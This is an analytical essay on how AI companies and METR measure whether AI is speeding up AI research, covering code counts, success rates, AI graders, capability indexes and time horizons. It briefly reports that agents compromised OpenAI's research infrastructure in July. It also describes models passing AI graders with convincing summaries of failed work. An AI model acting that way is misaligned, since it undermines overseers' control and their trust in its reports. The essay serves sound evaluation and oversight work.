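Anthropic counts the lines of code that its engineers merge into the company's shared codebase. The daily number per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, the number had increased eightfold. Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

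Anthropic also tries to identify who or what wrote each line of code. In May 2026 it attributed more than 80% of merged code to Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before it launched Claude Code in February 2025. Its attribution system has gaps, and other software generated some of the remaining lines automatically, so people probably wrote less than 20%. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code that engineers never merge.

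*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) reports, citing the company's securities filing, that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If the filing counts code the same way as the earlier figure, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and it is hard to believe that engineers became five times as productive in three months.

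Kwa's reasoning about the earlier figure is also less convincing for the 45x. His simplest model takes the square root of the increase in code, so it would now give a productivity gain of 6.7x instead of 2.8x. He assumes that the extra code is as good as the old, but this gets less plausible as the total grows, because engineers presumably wrote the most valuable code first.

A reader commenting on Kwa's post raised another problem. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could only double their research, and so only double the code it needs. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that code has partly replaced other kinds of work, or that much of it isn't needed. In an example from another comment, AI made it easier to try out product ideas in code, but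 good ideas turned up about as often as before.

The share of code that AI writes is also hard to convert into a productivity gain. If AI wrote 90% of the code and people wrote the rest as quickly as before, engineers would produce ten times as much code, but Redwood Research guessed in a post that the real productivity gain would be less than 2x, because AI makes it easy to generate large amounts of low-value code.

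Code counts have been rising well beyond the AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Some of the increase may come from new users, but it suggests that code has become so easy to produce that its volume is much less informative than it once was.

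Output counts also don't measure quality. Many Anthropic staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026. Claude now checks proposed changes before engineers merge them, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. If a company responds to such a bottleneck by reviewing less carefully, its count of merged code will go up.

### Experiments and the missing control group

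An experiment is closer to research progress than a line of code, because each one at least tries to answer a question. But OpenAI's record count in August 2026 came after a large increase in computing power. Suppose that at another company, 100 researchers run 1,000 experiments a month. A year later the company has 120 researchers, twice the computing power and agents for everyone, and it runs 3,000. Experiments per researcher have risen from 10 to 25. How much of that increase the agents could have caused depends on what would have limited the number without them:

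| What would have limited the number | Experiments expected without agents | Increase left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,200 | 2.5x |
| People and computers (labor exponent 0.4) | about 1,630 | 1.8x |
| Computers only | 2,000 | 1.5x |

OpenAI divides by the number of experimenters, which amounts to assuming that only people are scarce. This removes the effect of hiring, but it also credits agents with any increase that came from new computers.

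Even the remaining 1.5x may not be a gain in research. If the computers were always busy, doubling them would allow 2,000 experiments of the old size, so the company could have run 3,000 only by making them a third smaller on average. The count would be the same whether agents designed smaller tests that were just as informative or launched hundreds of trivial ones.

Dividing the number of experiments by the number of active experimenters can also mislead. If agents make it easy for managers to run an occasional experiment, those managers count as active experimenters and lower the average, even though the company is doing more research.

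Company rules can also change which research the computers are used for, even when total use barely changes. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI restricted some kinds of training. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on its newest class of models, Astra, went to runs testing safety and security improvements. OpenAI restricted Astra further on August 7, and the computing power allocated to those models fell by 59% over the following week. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, so total use of the computers stayed nearly the same.

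None of these records has a control group, because companies give agents to staff to get work done, not to run an experiment. Johnston and colleagues found that use of Codex within OpenAI was nearly universal, which leaves few non-users for comparison. Comparing heavy users with light users introduces the selection effects that METR considers typical of data from wide deployment. Comparing this year with last year avoids differences between people, but the computers, the staff and the research have all changed.

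A company could separate some of these causes by also randomizing agent budgets in the experiment that Whitfill, Wu and Cunningham proposed, which gives teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the experiment would measure the value of additional agents but not of the first ones.

### Success on requested tasks

A success rate is a closer measure of useful work because it counts only tasks that turned out well. OpenAI estimates it by having an AI agent classify task outcomes using evidence in records of researchers' sessions. It groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed to do them. In September, OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July, though people had stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

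The November post used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents finished without intervention. By that measure, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled to 46% between March and October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they give agents, so better agents may not account for the whole improvement.

A change in the mix of requests could raise the overall success rate even if the agents don't improve. OpenAI's success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to serve models. If a tenth of the requests were for monitoring and the rest were for serving code, the overall rate would be about 30%. If monitoring grew to four tenths, the rate would rise to about 47%. The mix can also hide improvement, because researchers may give better agents harder tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this bias, since two tasks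 of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

Udinmwen also misreads the measure by describing agents as failing 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in serving models. That 75% can include tasks that the agent completed after a researcher stepped in, and the agent may still have saved a good deal of time on those.

Anthropic similarly has a Claude model read each Claude Code session and mark it successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one example, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take a person two to three days.

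The two companies' rates aren't comparable, partly because they seem to treat unclear outcomes differently. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. OpenAI's September analysis excluded uncertain outcomes, so the success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%. Under Anthropic's rule, which requires clear success, it would be 40%. The gap will widen if agents take on more open-ended research, where it is often unclear for months whether the work was good.

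These records help measure autonomy as well as uplift, and one change can affect the two very differently. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten tasks that would each take her six hours by hand. She spends half an hour per task briefing the agent and checking its work. The agent completes three tasks unaided and four with an hour of her help on each, and it fails at three, which she then does herself. The ten tasks take her 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 hours instead of 60, a speedup of 2.2x. If the three unaided successes had also needed an hour of help each, the agent's rate of unaided success would have dropped from 30% to zero, but her speedup would have dropped only to 2.0x.

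A company measuring uplift from session records needs to know how often people stepped in and how long they spent helping the AI, checking its work and redoing it.

Usage records have a big advantage over most tests as evidence of autonomy because they come from real research. But the number of interventions depends on the researcher as well as the agent. In October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Someone supervising four agents may interrupt each one less often simply because she is watching it less closely.

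The user's expertise also affects how much an agent does without further instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It found that in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. It also found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. A laboratory of experts could therefore record more independent work than another company using the same model.

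### The share of research that AI leads

A success rate covers only the work that people choose to delegate. If researchers gave agents a third of their two-to-four-hour tasks, an unaided success rate of 46% would mean agents completed about 15% of all such tasks alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, tries to cover all of the company's AI research and development. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

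Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. This is close to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5 and falls short of full autonomy. According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude generated.

The weights matter because AI changes how long people spend on each task. Suppose researchers spend 50 hours a week on data preparation and 50 on planning, until an agent takes the lead on data preparation and cuts the human time it needs to 5 hours. Weighted by the old hours, AI leads 50% of the work. Weighted by the new hours, it leads 5 out of 55, or 9%. The first figure measures how much of the former job AI has taken over, and the second reflects where people now spend their time. Neither weighting works perfectly over several years, because researchers also take on tasks that nobody did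 before.

If 26% is a share of the old hours, then by Amdahl's law, eliminating all human time on the AI-led work would let people get through their old mix of tasks only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times, as fast. AI may also speed up the other 74%, which the index doesn't count as AI-led. So the 26% is compatible with the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's researchers estimated in their March poll, but is only weak evidence for it.

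The growth from under 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the 26% itself, but some of it could come from a small change in how much of each task Claude did. If Claude did just under half of many tasks in February and just over half in August, all of those tasks would newly count as led by Claude. Publishing the full distribution of ratings would show whether this happened.

### When AI models grade AI work

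AI graders make these success rates possible, because no company could have people read every session. They are also cheap to rerun when someone questions the definition of success. But their mistakes can make the success rate appear to rise or fall when it hasn't changed.

Suppose agents actually succeed at 20% of tasks, and a grader wrongly fails 10% of the successes and wrongly passes 10% of the failures. The reported success rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%, or 26%. Now suppose a new model is no better at the tasks but writes more convincing summaries of its work, so the grader passes 30% of its failures. The reported rate rises to 42%.

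A company can correct for this by having people grade a random sample of the same sessions without seeing the AI's verdict:

true success rate = (reported rate − share of failures wrongly passed) ÷ (1 − share of failures wrongly passed − share of successes wrongly failed)

In the example, (0.42 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) gives the true 20%. The company would have to repeat the human check for each new model, and human graders make mistakes too.

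Anthropic used a different check to study research judgment. It collected 129 moments from real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It rated the model's idea better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

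Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had done badly, so the results don't show that Claude generally has better judgment. To see whether the judge simply favored AI, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases.

This makes the crudest kind of bias less likely, but it doesn't show how often the judge was right. The AI judge could see what followed from the researcher's choice but had to guess what would have followed from the model's. Uplift is hard to measure because it also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

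### What companies choose to publish

AI companies collect nearly all of these figures about themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

A company that sells coding agents benefits from showing that its own staff use them heavily, but the same evidence could bring it closer to a threshold in its safety policy. It can also choose which figures to release, and if it changes its method, trends become harder to follow from one report to the next. To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published caveats that make their own results less impressive, but these don't tell outsiders what the companies left out.

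Some other measures would be harder to inflate than lines of code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computers, rather than labor. Time records would show which tasks still need people and so are likely to limit further gains. The capital share should rise as AI replaces labor, but it will also rise if a company just builds more data centers.

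Recorded work time can also rise for reasons other than a change in what AI can do. OpenAI found that contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% from January through September 2026. It links the increase to new hires, staff moving from other areas and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

Outside assessors can check more than readers of a blog post, but may not be able to publish what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and its agreement with Anthropic let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

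Access to the data can change the conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the same data and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would monitor measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. They could draw their own sample of sessions, have people grade it, and run last year's sessions through this year's grader. They would also need the right to publish the error rates.

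## Checking whether AI progress itself has sped up

If a safety policy sets its threshold at a doubled pace of progress, the direct test is to plot the capabilities of successive models against time and see whether the trend line has become steeper. This test doesn't require estimating researchers' productivity, which can rise several times over without doubling the pace of progress. It does require a scale that covers the models of both 2024 and 2026, and few benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, remain useful that long.

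### Putting models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on Epoch AI's collection of scores from 41 benchmarks. To combine them, Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise as models pass that difficulty:

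expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. If the slope is 0.2, a model 10 points more capable should score 88%, and one 20 points more capable should score 98%. An error of one percentage point in the score changes the estimated capability by 0.2 points at 50%, but by nearly 3 points at 98%. The larger error results from saturation, when scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer measures improvement. An index made mostly of easy tests can still rank the best models, but the ranking will be very noisy.

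The index also has no natural unit. If its designers assume a different spread of difficulty among the hardest tasks, the top of the scale stretches or compresses, and the recent slope changes.

### Choosing where the slope changes

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, often called AECI, which includes models it hasn't released. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, few scores link Anthropic's internal results to the public ones, so the two indexes aren't directly comparable. Anthropic splits its trend at an earlier model, fits a line to each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, the ratio ranged from 1.86x to 4.28x, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score less certain.

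One unusually good model can produce different estimates of a speedup, depending on which older model it is compared with. Suppose an index rises by 1.5 points a month and a new model lands 6 points above the trend. Its gain over a model eight months older is 18 points instead of 12, or 1.5 times the old pace. Its gain over a model two months older is 9 points instead of 3, or three times the old pace. Neither calculation shows whether later models will keep improving faster.

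*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, proposes using the index to detect rapid accelerations in AI progress. Epoch AI cautions that the paper's method assumes a single breakpoint, but a real acceleration may be more gradual. In that case, no single point would correctly split the trend.

### How long a doubling can stay hidden

Even a sudden doubling takes time to show up. Suppose the old slope is 1.5 points a month, it doubles to 3, and the company releases a model at the moment of the change and every two months afterward. The scores scatter around the trend because of noisy tests and differences between models. If the company fits a new line to these releases, the standard error of its slope is:

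standard error = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances between each release date and the average date)

After four months there are three releases, at months 0, 2 and 4. The squared distances of these dates from their mean add up to 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. With a scatter of 2 points, the standard error of the slope is 2 ÷ √8, or about 0.7 points a month. The slope has risen by 1.5 points a month, which is about 2.1 standard errors.

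| Months since the doubling | Rise in slope, 2-point scatter | Rise in slope, 4-point scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 standard errors | 0.5 standard errors |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.4 |

If the company waits until the measured speedup reaches two standard errors, it needs about four months to detect the doubling with the less noisy index and about eight with the noisier one. In eight months at the doubled pace, the company's models gain 24 points, which would have taken sixteen months at the old pace.

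These delays are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the company knows the old slope exactly and when to start the new line. The table also shows only the expected result. For an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the company would have to wait about six months with the quieter index or ten with the noisier one. An acceleration to 1.5 times the old pace would take eight months to reach two standard errors even with the quieter index. Scoring a model every month instead of every two would cut the delay with the noisier index only from eight months to about six.

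A model's score also reflects research that people did before and during its training, so a speedup in research shows up in scores only after a delay. A company can shorten the delay by scoring internal models as soon as they are ready, but an outsider who sees only public releases will learn of the speedup later.

### What Anthropic concluded in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covered the company's models up to July 15. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes its finding that the Opus models were on the trend line extrapolated from earlier progress, while the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. An unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index used to measure this trend, or about a month of progress, but it did much better on CoBench, a test built from problems in Anthropic's own past work.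 Mowshowitz guesses that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't train it for a broad range of skills.

Anthropic believed that AI had not caused the jump to Mythos Preview. *Autonomy Threat Models*, another summary of the April system card, lists the company's four reasons. First, Anthropic had traced the gains to specific advances by human researchers and confirmed this by interviewing them. Second, the slope reflected the work that went into building the model, so it couldn't include anything the model later contributed. Third, a fourfold gain in researchers' output was too small to double the pace of progress. Fourth, early claims that AI had made major discoveries had not held up.

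The interviews are good evidence that people had the important ideas, but they can't rule out that AI helped people reach those ideas sooner. One researcher later told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. If one of those extra experiments succeeds, the researcher can truthfully call the result a human advance, even though nobody would have run the experiment without AI.

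Anthropic said in August that AI had sped up the overall pace of its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two",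 and it was right, since none of these measurements can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### METR's estimate in November

METR's own assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, used more recent data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models itself. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

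In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had since March 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. This range matters more than the 95% interval because collecting more scores for the same models wouldn't narrow the range much.

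Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR offered two explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the change look bigger than it was.

The unreleased models helped show whether the change would last. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, with the same slope before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and reports that they raised the estimate from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9x. METR concluded only that the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible.

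Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3x or 3x wouldn't have surprised them. The conclusion also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and it applied only to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

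It is less clear whether Anthropic has met its own threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it probably has. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, whereas METR's 1.9x uses the average pace over nineteen months. If the fastest sustained pace was 20% above that average, the ratio falls to 1.6x. But the policy also applies if Anthropic expects a doubling it hasn't yet observed. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

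### Working out how much of the change AI caused

A steeper slope alone doesn't show that AI sped up progress, because more computing power, more staff, a larger budget, or a good idea that opened up a series of easy improvements would have the same effect. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor.

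METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. Taken literally, it means AI accounted for 0.72 of the 0.9 rise in pace. Progress would then have been 1.18 times its old rate without AI, compared with 1.9 times with it, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

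That calculation assumes that research would have stayed as easy as before. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so progress might have slowed without AI. If it would have slowed to 0.8 times the old rate, AI made it 2.4 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. AI could even double the amount of research without changing the slope, if each improvement came to need twice as much research. Mowshowitz raised this as a possible reason why the August trend looked so straight, but thought it "a stretch".

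Algorithmic efficiency helps separate AI's contribution from the effect of bigger training runs. It measures how much computing power is needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability. If a score that took 90 units of computing power last year takes 30 now, efficiency has tripled. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the same scores as the index to estimate how fast efficiency is improving. Training larger models doesn't alone raise efficiency, although hiring people or running more experiments can.

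An evaluator therefore also needs records of the company's research staff and computing power for experiments. Suppose efficiency improves at twice its usual pace in a year when the company has twice as many researchers as it would have had at its usual growth rate. With a labor exponent of 0.4 and no extra computing power for experiments, the added staff account for a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.3x, so AI and everything else account for the remaining 1.5x. If the company also had three times its usual computing power for experiments, the added staff and computing power together would account for a factor of 2^0.4 × 3^0.6, or about 2.6x. That would more than explain the doubling, unless problems had become harder.

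Evidence about how much AI speeds up researchers provides another check, because AI can't have doubled the pace of progress if it barely helps them. Cotra calculates that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times the labor if labor and computing power matter equally, or about ten times after allowing for harder problems. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The similarity between these figures is weak evidence, since Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and METR considered the polls very loose evidence. Staff had reported a fourfold gain in March, which was a reason to doubt that AI had doubled the pace, but the October figure is high enough to remove that reason.

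### If the acceleration compounds

A delay of eight months would matter more if the pace kept increasing than if it doubled only once. Cotra worries that better models will speed up the research that produces still better ones. Suppose the pace doubles whenever the index rises by 18 points, which took a year at the old slope. After the first doubling, the next 18 points take six months and the following 18 take three. With the noisier index, the company would confirm the first doubling eight months after it happened, when the second was already two months old.

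Anthropic shares some of this concern. Its August report called the doubling "a potential early warning" of a period of much faster progress, in which automated research would produce the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in effective compute within a year.

The speedup won't necessarily compound. Cotra points out that if problems keep getting harder, AI has to provide more and more uplift just to sustain the faster pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't properly check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

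A company worried that AI progress will compound can't wait for a statistically clear change in slope. In its May review, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning. One option is to forecast the next model's score while it is still training and compare the forecast with the old trend, though the forecast could be wrong.

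## Testing agents on research tasks with automatic scoring

A developer can give a new model a set of research tasks and have results within weeks, long before it could tell from later models whether the trend has changed. If a program scores the work, repeating the test on the next model takes little human time. But automatic scoring only works for tasks where a program can check success, and open-ended research usually needs expert judges.

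### Building the test

The best-known early test of this kind is RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in November 2024. It covers research engineering, the part of AI research that consists of building, running and improving experiments.

An evaluator first chooses tasks that resemble real research and that a strong researcher could keep making progress on for hours. RE-Bench has seven such tasks. One is to speed up a fine-tuning script without changing what it does, and another is to write a faster kernel, a small program that runs directly on a graphics chip. Two others are to repair a language model whose internal data has been scrambled, and to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a training run too big to try.

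The evaluator then writes a scorer, a program that turns the finished work into a number. RE-Bench measures some tasks in seconds and others in prediction errors or problems solved, so METR put them all on one scale:

score = (final result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

The starting code that participants receive scores 0, and a strong reference solution prepared in advance scores 1. Scores on the speed tasks use the logarithm of running time, so each halving of the time raises the score by the same amount. If the starting script takes 240 seconds and the reference solution takes 120, a script that takes 60 seconds scores 2.

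Next, the evaluator sets budgets for time and computing power and has skilled people attempt the same tasks to establish a human baseline. For RE-Bench, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting code in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%, so the tasks were feasible but hard.

The model also needs tools and instructions that bring out its best performance, and finding them is called elicitation. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the software that will let it act as an agent, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then test it on a larger, separate set, because tuning the tools on the scored tasks would inflate the result.

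METR runs each of those tasks six times, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If an agent solves a task half the time, the success rate measured over six attempts has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. More attempts would reduce that error but wouldn't make the tasks more representative of research.

The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because equipment and tasks break and people have to check suspicious successes.

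### How the time limit changed the winner

RE-Bench compared experts with agents that ran on models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. With two hours in total per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The time totals could cover several attempts, with only the best one counted. For example, an agent could spend eight hours on 16 separate half-hour attempts. If each had a 5% chance of producing an excellent solution, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. Short attempts were productive because the agents could generate and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people. The experts gained more from extra time than the agents did.

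This way of using time depends on a scorer that can immediately pick out the best attempt. A researcher with 16 candidate explanations for a failed training run has no such scorer, and checking them all may take longer than finding one good explanation by hand. RE-Bench's comparison therefore favors agents in a way that many research problems would not.

The 2024 result is also far out of date. METR now includes RE-Bench in a larger set of tasks. In March 2026, it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people at least 16 hours, twice the length of RE-Bench's expert attempts.

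### The time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon as a summary measure for the larger set of tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The tasks come from RE-Bench, the HCAST collection and a set of shorter software problems. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

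To calculate the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*b* × log₂(*H* ÷ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, or how quickly the probability of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *H*, the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%.

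Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, *e*^(−0.6 × log₂(4 ÷ *t*)) has to equal 0.25, which means that 0.6 × log₂(4 ÷ *t*) is 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or 2.3 doublings, shorter than 4 hours. That gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes. The same curve gives these probabilities:

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
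|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised will usually care more about the 80% horizon, or a stricter one. For this agent, the 99% horizon would be just over a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

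A 4-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work for four hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on every task, six attempts at a task would have produced at least one success 98% of the time. On the third it always failed, more attempts would probably not have helped.

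### The latest estimates

The original paper put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, at about 50 minutes. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

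She treated the 12 hours as a rough estimate. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and Opus 4.6 had solved many of them. METR first reported about 14.5 hours for this model, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and logged a correction to its curve-fitting in March.

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview that same month. The Decoder reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and described this as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert reports that, as of October, METR still listed no horizons for the later models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

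The horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with an interval from 104 to 158 days. If that pace continued after March, the best models' horizon would have passed 60 hours by December, but METR's published tasks are not enough to confirm this.

### How good are the human times?

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the accuracy of the human completion times used to calculate it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to work from the same instructions as the agents. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task.

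These people start with little background, as a new contractor would. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily replace eight hours of an experienced researcher's work.

Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and a third gives up after 8. METR's method gives √(2 × 4.5), or 3 hours, although a typical person would probably need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A 16-hour horizon would become 20 to 24 hours.

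METR also has to estimate human times for tasks that lack reliable measurements, and Cotra notes that these estimates are more common among the long tasks. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 16 hours could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

The growth rate is much more reliable. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, since an error that doubles all the horizons leaves their growth unchanged. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short. True growth would then be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

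Equal growth in the horizon also doesn't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

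These problems make a fixed horizon, such as 40 hours, a poor threshold for a safety policy, because two reasonable ways of treating the human times could put the same model on opposite sides of it.

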